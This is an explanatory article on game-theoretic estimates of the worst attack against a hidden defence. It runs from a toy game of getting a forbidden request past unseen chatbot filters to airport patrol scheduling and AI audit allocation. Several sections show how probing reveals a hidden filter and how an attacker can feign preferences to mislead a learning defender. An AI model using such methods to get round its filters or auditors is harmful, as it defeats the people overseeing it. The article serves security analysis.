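# Estimating the worst attack on an AI defence that the attacker cannot see

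## What counts as the worst attack on a hidden defence

A hidden defence is a safeguard whose design, settings or current state the attacker does not know. Many computer systems rely on one. A chatbot may sit behind filters that read every request, a fraud classifier may use a cut-off score that only its owner knows, and the monitoring software on a company network may watch different machines from week to week. Before releasing such a system, its owner wants to know how much harm a capable attacker could do, which depends on what the attacker can work out about the defence. The worst attack on a hidden defence is therefore the most harmful one that an attacker could choose using only beliefs about the defence and perhaps a few observations of it.

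Most of the tools for estimating the worst attack on a hidden defence come from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. Researchers may solve the whole game between attacker and defender, compute or train the best attack against one particular defence, or look for an attack that works against a whole class of possible defences without knowing which one is in place. All three approaches use the same definitions, which can be introduced with a game small enough to solve by hand.

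### Two filters and two routes

A *defender* runs a service and can put one of two filters in front of it, A or B. An *attacker* wants to get a forbidden request through, has two ways of trying, and gets one attempt. These are the attacker's chances of success:

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Filter B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

We measure harm by the attack's chance of success. The attacker wants to raise this chance and the defender wants to lower it, so they are playing a *zero-sum game*, in which any gain for one player is an equal loss for the other. Each player has two possible moves, which make up that player's *action space*.

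Suppose first that the defender permanently installs one filter and everybody knows which one. The attacker takes route 2 against filter A, succeeding with probability 0.6, and route 1 against filter B, succeeding with probability 0.8. A is therefore the best filter when the choice is fixed and known.

A defender can do better by choosing a filter at random and keeping the choice secret. A plan that picks among actions with fixed probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. If the defender uses A with probability p, route 1 succeeds with probability 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, and route 2 with probability 0.6p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. The attacker's *best response*, the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy, is whichever route is more likely to succeed. Using A more often weakens route 1 and strengthens route 2, so the defender's worst case is lowest where the two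 probabilities are equal. This happens at p = 0.6, where any attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.44, compared with 0.6 against the best fixed filter.

The attacker can do the same calculation. Taking route 1 with probability q gives 0.6 − 0.4q against A and 0.2 + 0.6q against B. These are equal at q = 0.4, where both are again 0.44. The two mixtures form a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) gives a closed formula for games of this size. Let u₀₀ and u₀₁ be the success of routes 1 and 2 against A, and u₁₀ and u₁₁ their success against B. The defender should then use A with probability (u₁₁ − u₁₀) / (u₀₀ − u₀₁ − u₁₀ + u₁₁), which here is −0.6 / −1.0, or 0.6. The formula applies when the results lie between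 0 and 1. Otherwise one of the players has a fixed choice that is at least as good as mixing. Larger zero-sum games need linear programming or, in poker, methods that reduce *regret*, which is how much better a fixed action would have done than what the player did.

Both calculations end at 0.44 because of John von Neumann's minimax theorem, which says that in every finite zero-sum game the least expected harm the defender can guarantee equals the most the attacker can guarantee. This number is the *value* of the game. An attacker who doesn't know how often the defender uses A can still succeed with probability 0.44, whichever filter is running, by taking route 1 in 40% of attacks. The defender could publish the 60/40 odds and lose nothing, as long as the draw stays secret.

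### Hidden moves and simultaneous moves

The calculation above treated the two players as if they chose at the same moment, although a real defender installs a filter before the attacker arrives. This order does not matter as long as the attacker cannot see the defender's choice. Alvim and colleagues call a game "simultaneous" when the players choose independently, even if they choose at different times.

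A player's *information set* contains all the situations that the player cannot tell apart from what it has observed. If the filter is invisible, "A is running" and "B is running" belong to the same information set, so the attacker must act the same way in both. The attacker therefore has only two plans, route 1 or route 2, just as in the simultaneous game. Every pairing of a filter with a route also has the same payoff as before, so this is the same game.

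If the attacker can see the filter, there are two information sets, and a plan has to name a route for each. One of the four possible plans, which an attacker who cannot see the filter could not follow, is to take route 2 against A and route 1 against B. If the defender draws A 60% of the time, this plan succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68. The defender would do better to leave A in place, because the random draw sometimes uses the weaker filter against an attacker who knows it is there. Randomising helps this defender only if the attacker cannot see which filter was drawn.

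Hiding the defender's choice can also make a system's output harder to interpret. Alvim and colleagues study this effect on attackers who try to infer a secret from a program's output. In one example, a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether to announce a secret bit or its opposite. Each version of the program leaks the bit completely if the attacker knows which one is running, but the hidden mixture leaks nothing, because the attacker can't tell whether the bit has been flipped. They prove that a hidden mixture never leaks more than the weighted average of its parts. In the filter game, the two are equal. A tester who estimates data leakage by averaging over the possible settings may therefore overestimate it, possibly by a lot.

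### Three kinds of ignorance

"The attacker cannot see the defence" can describe quite different situations, and the worst attack is not the same in all of them.

In the mildest case, the attacker lacks only the result of the draw. They know the table and that the defender uses filter A 60% of the time, but not which filter is running today, so they can calculate the best response. If the defender drifts to using A 90% of the time, the attacker can exploit this by taking route 2, which then succeeds with probability 0.56.

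An attacker who does not know the odds either has to supply a *belief*, a probability for each defence it may be facing. In the example, an attacker should take route 1 if its belief in A is below 0.6 and route 2 if it is above. Claude Shannon argued in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) that this case reduces to ignorance of the draw. A codebreaker who does not know what type of cipher the enemy uses can treat the type as part of the unknown key and assign each type a probability by best estimate. The mathematics is the same, but the probabilities are now the attacker's own and may be wrong.

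Test attacks can make a defence look safer than it is if the tester has wrong beliefs about it. Suppose the defender has permanently installed filter A, but the tester is sure that it is filter B. The tester tries route 1, expecting it to succeed 80% of the time. It succeeds 20% of the time, so the tester reports 0.2. That figure is accurate for route 1, but the worst attack against A succeeds 60% of the time, three times as often.

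Shannon thought that in practical cryptography only extreme errors in the starting probabilities would cause significant errors in the quantities that matter, because the number of possible messages grows exponentially and his measures are logarithmic. In the filter game, small errors can have large effects. If an attacker's belief in A rises from 0.59 to 0.61, the attacker switches from route 1 to route 2, which raises the success rate against a fixed A from 0.2 to 0.6.

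Each side must also guess what the other believes. A defender who expects the attacker to bet on B will install A, an attacker who foresees this will bet on A, and so on without end. Game theorists usually stop this regress by using a *Bayesian game*, which assumes that chance draws each player's private characteristics, or "type", from a distribution that everybody knows. With a new AI system, however, it is hard to say where a shared distribution of possible defences would come from.

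An attacker who starts out ignorant of the filter may still be able to probe it. Suppose the filter is picked once, with the 60/40 odds, and stays in place while the attacker makes a trial attempt by route 1 without penalty. Failure is more likely under A, so a failed trial raises the attacker's belief in A from 0.6 to 0.48/0.56, about 0.86, and the attacker switches to route 2. A successful trial lowers it to 0.12/0.44, about 0.27, and the attacker stays with route 1. Averaged over both cases, the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.584. This is more than half of the way from the success rate of an attacker who sees nothing (0.44) to that of one who sees the draw (0.68), and further trials close the rest of the gap.

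If the attacker can probe without limit, the defender does better by always using filter A, at 0.6, than by using the 60/40 draw. If the defender can draw a new filter before every attempt, the attacker learns nothing about the next draw from earlier trials, and the figure stays at 0.44. So an estimate for a system open to probing means little without the number of attempts and the rate at which the defence changes. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes such conditions part of the definition of an attack. It describes the attacker by a set of capabilities, with a flag for whether the attacker can see the model and settings for whether it can choose the context in which the model learns or answers.

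The same two filters have now produced six different numbers:

| Defence | What the attacker knows | Success of the chosen attack |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Nothing; wrongly expects B | 0.2 |
| A 60% of the time | The odds | 0.44 |
| A 60% of the time, filter stays | The odds and one trial result | 0.584 |
| Always A | The filter | 0.6 |
| A 60% of the time | The draw | 0.68 |
| Always B | The filter | 0.8 |

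### Exploitability

To compare defences, researchers often use *exploitability*: how much a strategy loses to its best-responding opponent, compared with optimal play. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write a player's loss as

δᵢ(πᵢ) = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)),

where πᵢ is the player's strategy, b(πᵢ) is the opponent's best response to it, vᵢ is the player's expected payoff and vᵢ* is the value of the game to that player. The defender's payoff is minus the harm. For a permanent filter A the loss is −0.44 − (−0.6) = 0.16. For an even split between the filters, where the attacker's best response is route 1 at 0.5, it is 0.06. For the 60/40 mixture it is zero.

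A defender with zero exploitability can still let attacks through. The 60/40 defender lets through 44% of them. Its zero exploitability means only that no other way of using these two filters would guarantee a lower rate, so a defender who wants one needs a better filter.

Timbers and colleagues calculate the exploitability of a pair of strategies by adding up both players' losses and dividing by the number of players. The game's value cancels out of the sum, which helps because finding the value is in general as hard as finding optimal play. For example, if the defender always uses A and the attacker always uses route 1, the attacker could have got 0.6 and the defender could have held the attacker to 0.2. The losses therefore add up to 0.4, and the exploitability of the pair is 0.2.

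The opponent in this definition knows the strategy but not the draw. In poker, it would know how its rival plays every possible hand, but it would not see the rival's cards. When Timbers and colleagues train such opponents, their program guesses the hidden cards using the exact probabilities that the rival's strategy implies. Letting it use the real cards would give it more knowledge than a best response is allowed to have. In the filter game, knowing the draw makes the difference between 0.44 and 0.68.

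### Upper and lower bounds on harm

A tester who does not know how much the real attacker knows can err on the side of caution by assuming that the attacker knows everything. Extra knowledge cannot reduce what an attacker can achieve, since the attacker can ignore it. The best attack by someone who sees the draw is therefore at least as good as the best attack by someone who does not, so 0.68 is an upper bound on the harm from any less informed attacker facing the 60/40 defender. This bound may be loose. Here it is about one and a half times the true figure, and an owner who relied on it might replace the 60/40 mixture with a permanent A, which is the worse choice against an attacker who cannot see the draw.

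The upper bound holds only if the tester computes the best response exactly, over every action the attacker has. If there is a third route that nobody has thought of and it beats both filters 90% of the time, 0.68 is not an upper bound.

Computing the worst attack exactly is often impractical because it requires a pass through the whole game tree, the branching record of every sequence of moves and chance events. Timbers and colleagues call this barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, with about 10¹⁴ decision points, and intractable for the no-limit version, with about 10¹⁶⁰. Testers of large systems therefore search for strong attacks, by hand or by machine learning, and report the best one they find. The harm done by that attack is a lower bound on the worst case, because a better search might find a more harmful one.

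A search can stop well short of the worst attack, and the shortfall can be measured in the few cases where the exact answer is known. Timbers and colleagues tested their trained attacker on deliberately bad poker players in a version of hold'em with four betting options. Against a player who always calls, the most an attacker could win was 2.33 big blinds per game (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet). The trained attacker won 1.61, or 69% of that, while an older search method built on poker knowledge found 2.31. Against a player who acts at random, the trained attacker did better, winning 8.71 of a possible 8.80 while the older method found only 5.69. Someone who had run only one of the two methods, without the exact figure, could not have known whether its result was close to the maximum.

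Combining the two ideas, by giving testers full access to the defence and treating whatever they find as the worst case, gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on what the real attacker can do. Because the search is imperfect, its result is a lower bound on the harm from an attacker with full access. That result can be too low for the real attacker. A tester who knows that the filter is A but has only thought of route 1 will report 0.2, far below what an outsider could get by guessing well. It can also be too high, because an attack that depends on seeing the draw may not work as well for someone who cannot see it.

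### When the two sides do not want opposite things

Everything above assumed that the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, which is often false. A thief wants data that sells and a spammer wants clicks, and neither cares much how bad the damage is for the owner. Game theorists call a game *general-sum* when the players' gains and losses need not cancel out.

Suppose, in the same example, that success by route 2 is worth twice as much to the attacker as success by route 1, while both harm the defender equally. The defender now uses A only 30% of the time, and the attacker knows this. Route 1 succeeds with probability 0.62 and route 2 with probability 0.32. Because the reward for route 2 is doubled, the attacker values the routes at 0.62 and 0.64 and takes route 2. The actual harm is 0.32, which is lower than anything the defender could guarantee in the zero-sum game. Route 1 would do nearly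 twice as much harm, so it is still the most harmful attack even though this attacker would not choose it.

The phrase "worst attack" thus has two meanings, and the lower estimate is only as reliable as the defender's knowledge of what the attacker wants. If route 2 is worth 1.9 times as much to the attacker instead of twice as much, the attacker changes route and the harm rises to 0.62. A defender can benefit from the attacker's preferences through *commitment*, which means fixing a strategy first and letting the attacker observe it, as police forces do with patrol schedules. The upper bound also needs care, because extra knowledge never lowers the attacker's own best payoff but, in a general-sum game, may not increase the harm to the defender. The cautious estimate assumes an attacker who wants only to cause damage.

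### Kerckhoffs's principle and Pavlovic's reply

The standard assumption in cryptography is that the attacker knows nearly everything about the system. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without trouble. This covered the tables, code books and machines, but not the key. He reasoned that if a great many people have to carry secret equipment, any engagement that one of them takes part in may give it away. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, states the modern principle that security must lie only in the choice of keys and that designers should treat everything else as public. He adds that, more generally, any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

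Shannon made the same assumption in his theory, where the enemy knows the whole family of possible encodings and the probability of each key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because the owner of a system must expect the enemy to discover it eventually.

In the filter game, the table and the 60/40 odds are the system, and the draw is the key. A defender who follows Kerckhoffs plans for 0.44 and gets it even if the odds leak. A defender who installs A and hopes that nobody notices may get 0.2 while the attacker is mistaken, but the figure rises to 0.6 once the attacker corrects the mistake. Many undisclosed AI safeguards look more like this second case, because their owners keep them secret but do not draw them at random or change them often.

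Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, disputes Kerckhoffs's principle. He distinguishes a player's secrets, such as the cards in a hand, from the player's type, meaning its habits, preferences and methods. Only the secrets are hidden in a game of *imperfect information*, while a game of *incomplete information* hides the types too. Kerckhoffs and Shannon treat security as a game of imperfect information, in which the thief may know how the lock works as long as the key is safe. Pavlovic thinks real conflicts are games of incomplete information, since defenders study attackers, lure them into traps and learn their methods. He argues that if knowing the opponent's type helps, hiding one's own should help too.

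Pavlovic assumes that the attacker can read the system's code, because hiding a program's workings from someone who can run it is hard, and theorists have proved it impossible for some programs. The attack itself may still be hidden. Cryptographers usually ask how much computation an attack takes to run, but Pavlovic asks how much it takes to construct from the system's description. He calls this the attack's logical complexity. An attack might be quick to run but extremely hard to find. His example is a cipher that can only be broken by a method that would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP, a famous conjecture in computer science that was unproved when he wrote. Such a method might well exist, but the cipher could still protect a bank account holding a million dollars, because the thief would leave behind a proof that carries a prize of the same size.

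Pavlovic's paper offers definitions and a toy model, but no working system or measurements, and the defender wins in the model partly because the attacker keeps taking the bait. Still, Pavlovic has identified something that exploitability leaves out. Timbers and colleagues make a similar point about chess: a strong program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training an attacker needs to find the winning line. For a deployed system, it matters whether an attack takes an afternoon or years to find, even if the eventual success rate is the same.

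Keeping a design secret also has a drawback, because it keeps out people who would have reported a flaw. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, model hackers who choose between examining an open system, at no cost, and a closed one, at some cost. Honest and malicious hackers are equally skilled, but malicious hackers tend to gain more from a flaw, so they are more willing to accept the cost of examining the closed system. In equilibrium, if someone finds a flaw, the first finder is more likely to be malicious when the system is closed. If there are enough hackers and the highest malicious rewards are large enough, the overall chance that a malicious hacker finds a flaw first is also higher for closed systems. The result depends on at least some honest hackers being able to examine open systems at no cost, and it does not carry over directly if everyone faces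 even a small cost.

The model covers who finds a flaw first but does not estimate the resulting harm, so it does not refute Pavlovic. Both arguments depend on how hard it is to find an attack, and finding one is getting easier. Park and Park note that AI tools have made it far more efficient to discover vulnerabilities and have enabled many more people to do so, while human developers struggle to keep up with the repairs. If a defence is safe only because attacks on it are hard to construct, its safety has to be re-estimated each time the attackers' tools improve.

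## Police patrols with plain-clothes officers

Security forces have used game theory to plan patrols since 2007. Their problem resembles the choice between two filters, but with more options for both attacker and defender. A police force has too few officers to guard every place, and anyone who watches for long enough can learn how often officers patrol each one. If some officers wear plain clothes, the watcher cannot tell how many officers there are.

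The standard model is the *Stackelberg security game*. The defender first commits to a probability for each possible patrol. The attacker learns these probabilities through surveillance but does not know where the officers are on a given day. The attacker then chooses one target.

### ARMOR and IRIS

Two deployed systems made the model well known. ARMOR randomizes where police at Los Angeles International Airport set up road checkpoints and which terminals their dog patrols visit. The police have used it since August 2007 and had inspected 285,589 vehicles at its checkpoints by January 2009, according to *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010). They can adjust or override ARMOR's schedule through an interface described in *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009). IRIS schedules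 officers of the US Federal Air Marshal Service, who travel undercover on passenger flights. The service began using it on a limited scale in October 2009.

Each target in these games has four payoffs, one for each player if a patrol covers the target and one for each if it does not. Jain and colleagues give this illustration:

| | Covered | Uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | 5 | −20 |
| Attacker | −10 | 30 |

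Let c be the probability that a patrol covers the target, D₁ and D₀ the defender's payoffs with and without cover, and A₁ and A₀ the attacker's. If the attacker chooses this target, the two sides expect

defender: c × D₁ + (1 − c) × D₀

attacker: c × A₁ + (1 − c) × A₀

With the numbers above, the defender's expected payoff at coverage c is 25c − 20 and the attacker's is 30 − 40c. Once coverage passes 75%, the attacker expects to lose by attacking and prefers not to attack. The model requires only that coverage helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The payoffs need not sum to zero, and in the deployed systems they don't.

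The payoffs depend on the schedule only through whether the attacked target is covered, which makes the game much smaller. Three guards can protect ten sites in 120 different combinations, but *IRIS*, by Tsai, Rathi and colleagues, needs only ten numbers, the coverage probability of each site. Air marshals complicate this because they can only board a flight in a city they have already reached, so IRIS assigns them to whole tours of flights. It also needs payoffs for tens of thousands of flights, so it calculates them from attributes such as the number of passengers and the flight path, whereas experts at the airport had entered four values for each of ten targets.

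The usual solution is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*. The defender chooses the coverage that gives the defender the best result when the attacker plays a best response to it. If several targets are equally good for the attacker, the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender. The usual justification for breaking ties in the defender's favour is that the defender can slightly reduce coverage of that target, so that the attacker strictly prefers it.

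This tie can matter a lot. *Stackelberg Security Games*, by Sinha, Fang and colleagues, gives an example with four targets and two officers. The last column, calculated from the example's payoffs, shows the defender's expected payoff if the attacker chooses that target.

| Target | Defender: covered / uncovered | Attacker: covered / uncovered | Equilibrium coverage | Defender expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
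| 1 | 0 / −1 | −1 / 1 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −1 / −2 | −4 / 2 | 0.33 | −1.67 |
| 3 | 0 / −3 | −4 / 4 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| 4 | −2 / −10 | −5 / 10 | 0.67 | −4.67 |

The attacker expects a payoff of exactly zero at every target, so in equilibrium they attack target 1 and the defender loses 0.5. As with the two filters, a small mistake about what the attacker wants can make this estimate wrong. If the attacker values target 4 slightly more than the defender thinks, they will attack it instead, and the defender will lose more than nine times as much.

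### Hiding a patrol

So far the attacker has known how many officers there are. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, Guo, An and colleagues let the defender disguise some of them. Their example is a police station with three districts, A, B and C. The station has one patrol on half of all days (the weak station) and two on the other half (the strong station). If the attacker strikes an unguarded district, he gains 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the station loses the same amount. If a patrol is there, both sides get 0.

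Suppose the station shows all its patrols and the attacker knows how it divides their time. The weak station splits its one patrol evenly between A and B, and the attacker expects to gain 6 from attacking either. The strong station could guard A and B all the time, but the attacker would then attack C and gain 2. The strong station does better by covering A and B with probability 7/8 each and C with probability 1/4. The attacker then expects 1.5 in every district, so the strong station expects −1.5.

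Now suppose the strong station always puts its second patrol in plain clothes. The attacker sees one patrol every day, so weak and strong days fall into the same information set. If the strong station hides a patrol with probability h, an attacker who sees one patrol should believe that the station is strong with probability

0.5h / (0.5h + 0.5).

If the station always hides the patrol, h is 1 and the belief is one half, the same as before the attacker looked. (If it hid the patrol only half of the time, the belief would drop to a third, because the attacker would recognise many of the strong days.) The weak station divides its patrol between A and B as before, while the strong one now guards both all the time. In A or B the attacker expects 6 on a weak day and 0 on a strong day, an average of 3. C is never guarded but is worth only 2. The attacker therefore goes to A or B, and the strong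 station's result improves from −1.5 to 0. The weak station still expects −6, and the attacker's average gain over all days falls from 3.75 to 3.

The attacker cannot observe h, but Guo and colleagues assume that both sides expect the same equilibrium, which lets the attacker infer how often the station hides a patrol. This assumption is demanding for an attacker who does not know the station. An attacker who wrongly believed that the station was strong on more than two days in three would choose C, find it unguarded and take 2. The strong station would lose only 1.5 if it patrolled openly.

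For zero-sum games, Guo and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of the game with disguised patrols, each type of defender does at least as well as it would by committing openly. The open coverage of 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4 holds the attacker to 1.5 in every district, whatever the attacker believes, so a strong station with a hidden patrol can still use it and lose no more than 1.5. In equilibrium the station uses the best coverage against the attacker's actual choice, which cannot be worse. But the theorem only compares equilibria. The strong station loses nothing in equilibrium by guarding A and B all the time, but against an attacker who reasons differently, that coverage does not guarantee a loss of at most 1.5.

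The result can change when the game is not zero-sum. Suppose the station gains 8 by catching an attacker in C, perhaps because an arrest there leads to a wider gang, while the attacker's payoffs stay the same. With a hidden patrol nobody attacks C, so the strong station still gets 0. With both patrols in view, the attacker is again indifferent between the three districts and, by the tie rule, chooses C. The strong station then expects 1/4 × 8 − 3/4 × 2 = 0.5. It now does better with visible patrols because they steer the attacker to the district where a catch is valuable. By the same calculation, the reward in C must exceed 6 for visible patrols to be better, so a small departure from zero-sum would not be enough.

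Guo and colleagues also prove a theorem for general payoffs. If all types of defender have similar enough numbers of patrols that the same set of targets is worth attacking whichever type is on duty, there is an equilibrium in which no type does better with secrecy than with commitment. In that equilibrium, the attacker's mixture over targets depends on what the defender has at stake at each one. The mixture would be the same if the attacker knew the number of patrols, so the defender gains nothing by hiding it. The theorem doesn't apply to the police station because its second patrol changes the set of targets worth attacking, which includes C on a strong day but not on a weak one.

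Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and between one and eight patrols to find when secrecy does better than commitment. They made each defender payoff a weighted average of the attacker's payoff with its sign reversed and an unrelated random number. A weight of 1 on the reversed payoff gives a zero-sum game. On average, secrecy did better when this weight was above about 0.93, and commitment did better below it. They think that many security problems are this close to zero-sum, and that this helps to explain why real forces use both secrecy and openness. The threshold is an average over random games, so either approach could do better at a particular airport.

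A defender can also reveal part of the truth about where its guards are on a single day. In *Exploring Information Asymmetry in Two-Stage Security Games*, Xu, Rabinovich and colleagues consider air marshals on equally important flights. With nine marshals and 20 flights, each flight is guarded with probability 0.45. An attacker gains 1 on an unguarded flight and loses 1 on a guarded one, so the expected payoff from attacking is 0.1 and the attacker goes ahead. The defender loses 2 if the attacked flight is unguarded and gains 1 if it is guarded, so its expected payoff is −0.65.

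Now the captain announces a marshal on every guarded flight and on nine out of eleven unguarded ones. After an announcement, the chance of a marshal is one half, so the attacker's expected gain from attacking is zero and, by the tie rule, the attacker gives up. The one flight in ten without an announcement is always unguarded, so the attacker strikes and succeeds. The defender's expected result improves to −0.2, while the attacker's stays at 0.1. Xu and colleagues prove that such announcements never help in a zero-sum game, because the two sides have no outcome that both want to avoid.

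### A defender who does not know whether anyone is watching

A force that commits to published or observable probabilities assumes that the attacker has studied them. Some attackers don't, and then the two sides in effect move simultaneously. In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) ask what a defender should do when it cannot tell whether the attacker has studied the probabilities.

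One of their examples has three targets and a single guard. The attacker gets 1 from an unguarded target and 0 from a guarded one, whichever target it is. The defender gets nothing from an attack on an unguarded target, but a catch is worth 1 at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. There are two cautious ways to spread the guard's time. *Minimax* coverage makes the attacker's best payoff as small as possible, and *maximin* coverage makes the defender's own worst payoff as large as possible. In a zero-sum game they are the same thing. Here they are not:

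| Coverage of the three targets | Attacker's best chance of success | Defender's worst payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Maximin: 6/11, 3/11, 2/11 | 0.82 | 0.55 |

The maximin defender protects its own payoff by leaving the third target lightly guarded, because a catch there is worth so much. A tester who measures harm by successful attacks would consider this defence weaker, but one who uses the defender's payoffs would prefer it.

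Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in every security game with a single attack, the defender's Nash strategies are exactly the minimax ones. Extra coverage of a target helps the defender in proportion to the probability of an attack there multiplied by what the defender has at stake. By rescaling the attack probabilities, they turn any such game into a zero-sum game with the same equilibrium coverage. It follows that the defender cannot pick the "wrong" Nash equilibrium, because any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other.

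They then show that the commitment strategy is also a Nash strategy, provided that a patrol able to cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set. If a coverage plan left the attacker with more than the minimum, the defender could do better by adding cover to all the most tempting targets while keeping them the most tempting. In the three-target game, a guard who splits the time evenly is playing correctly whether or not the attacker is watching, but the defender's expected payoff differs. It is 1 if the attacker has seen the odds, because the attacker can then be steered to the third target, and only 6/11 in the simultaneous game.

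Checkpoints and dog patrols at the airport meet the condition, but air marshals do not, because a marshal who flies out has to fly back and so cannot guard only part of a tour. In simulations with ten targets, Korzhyk and colleagues found that breaking the condition seldom mattered when there was a single attack. The commitment strategy failed to be a Nash strategy in fewer than 6% of games, and in none once there were enough possible tours.

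It matters much more when the attacker can hit several targets at once. In another of their examples the defender has one guard, the attacker strikes two of three targets, and these are the payoffs:

| | Target 1: covered / uncovered | Targets 2 and 3: covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 |
| Attacker | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

An attack on target 1 is disastrous even if the target is guarded. If the attacker is watching, the defender should cover target 1 with probability 2/3 and the others with probability 1/6 each, which is just enough to divert both attacks to other targets. The expected loss is then 5. If the attacker is not watching, guarding target 1 deters nobody and reduces the loss by only 1 if it is attacked, so the defender should leave it open and divide the coverage between the other two. The attacker always strikes target 1, and the expected loss is 12.5.

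A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching can compare the two mistakes. If the defender uses the commitment coverage against an unwatching attacker who plays the equilibrium strategy, the defender loses about 12.8 instead of 12.5. If the defender leaves target 1 open and the attacker is watching, the defender loses 12.5 instead of 5. In this game it is clearly better to act as if the attacker is watching, but other payoffs could reverse the comparison.

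Korzhyk and colleagues suggest adding to the model a fixed probability that the attacker observes the coverage. If the commitment strategy is also a Nash strategy, it stays optimal in an equilibrium of this larger game, whatever that probability is. Otherwise the right coverage may be neither the commitment strategy nor a Nash strategy, and they leave a fast method for finding it to later work.

### Whether real attackers choose their best target

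All these results depend on the attacker calculating correctly. The evidence that terrorists do so is indirect. Korzhyk and colleagues cite studies indicating that terrorists plan attacks with some sophistication, and a terrorist manual showing that planners collect much of their information from public sources. This supports the assumption that attackers watch, but provides little evidence about whether they then pick the target with the highest expected payoff. An airport that has not been attacked provides no data on how attackers choose.

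Poachers and illegal fishers attack far more often, so researchers can fit models to what they do. Sinha and colleagues say that attackers of this kind cannot be expected to be fully strategic. Patrol planners for wildlife reserves therefore use models in which the attacker leans towards good targets without always choosing the best. In one such model, the probability of an attack on a target is proportional to

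e^(w × c + a),

where c is the coverage, a is the target's attractiveness and w is a negative number that researchers estimate from past attacks. Suppose w is −4 and two equally attractive targets have coverage of 0.25 and 0.75. The attacker picks the weaker one 88% of the time. One who always played a best response would pick it every time.

In a zero-sum game, such lapses can only help a defender who has prepared for the best response. With other payoffs they can hurt that defender, so the attacker who does the most harm need not be the most skilful. In the four-target game of Sinha and colleagues, the attacker has the same expected payoff from every target, so one who calculates poorly and picks at random loses nothing, but the defender's average loss rises from 0.5 to 2.08.

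Guo and colleagues tested how well their secrecy strategies stand up to such errors. In random zero-sum games with 30 targets, they let the attacker misjudge payoffs by up to 20%, or choose a target at random up to 20% of the time. The defender did nearly as well as one who knew exactly what the attacker would do. However, the researchers simulated these errors, chose their sizes for convenience, and did not test the strategies against real poachers or terrorists.

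### Attackers with unknown aims

A defender may also face several kinds of attacker without knowing which one will come. Jain and colleagues give each kind its own payoffs and a probability, and look for the coverage with the best average result when each kind responds in its own way. With one kind of attacker and ten targets, the calculation is manageable. For each target, a computer finds the best coverage that would make the attacker choose it, and then takes the best of the ten answers. With five kinds of attacker, there are 10⁵ (100,000) combinations of targets they could choose.

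Some programs avoid checking every combination, and ARMOR used the fastest one its designers knew of. But the general problem is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case quickly would also lead to fast methods for many other problems that have no known fast method. Korzhyk and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee even a good approximation in every case. They add that the exact methods available to them worked only for small security games.

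The defender could instead try to learn the attacker's payoffs by varying the coverage and watching where the attacks go. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows how an attacker can exploit this. One guard protects targets A and B, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker values A at 3 and B at 1. A defender who knew these values would cover A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. The attacker would then choose A, with an expected payoff of 0.75, and the defender's expected payoff would be −0.25.

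Suppose the attacker behaves throughout the learning period as if A were worth only 1. The defender learns to divide the guard evenly. The attacker keeps striking A and now expects a payoff of 1.5, while the defender's expected loss doubles to 0.5. The defender cannot detect this deception from the attacker's behaviour, because an attacker who really valued both targets equally could act in the same way.

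Gan and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the attacker to steer the defender into playing its maximin strategy, which the defender could have worked out without any observations. Their remedy is for the defender to commit to a rule for using what it has learned. For example, if the defender guards B with probability 0.49 instead of 0.5, an attacker who pretends to value both targets equally has to strike B to keep up the pretence. The attacker then gets only about 0.5, less than it would have got by behaving honestly. The proof assumes that the attacker is patient enough to keep pretending indefinitely, and it ignores what the attacker loses by pretending during the learning period.

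### Auditing AI development as a security game

In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using these games to decide where auditors of AI systems should look, and they describe three uses. Auditors of training data would randomly choose which human ratings to recheck, in case some raters are corrupting them on purpose. Evaluators would divide a limited number of reviewers, human or AI, among fields such as coding, medicine and law, based on how often a model fails in each field and how much damage a failure would do. Finally, a company with several models would decide which of them should handle which tasks, expecting trouble wherever it used the weaker ones.

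The proposal contains no experiments and no worked example of a game, so it can only be judged by how well the old model fits the new problem. The basic idea carries over easily, because auditors have too little time to check everything, some failures matter more than others, and people may try to work around a fixed checking routine. Kim and colleagues also credit the patrol systems with saving the US government over $100 million, but those systems protect places and vehicles that officers can physically guard.

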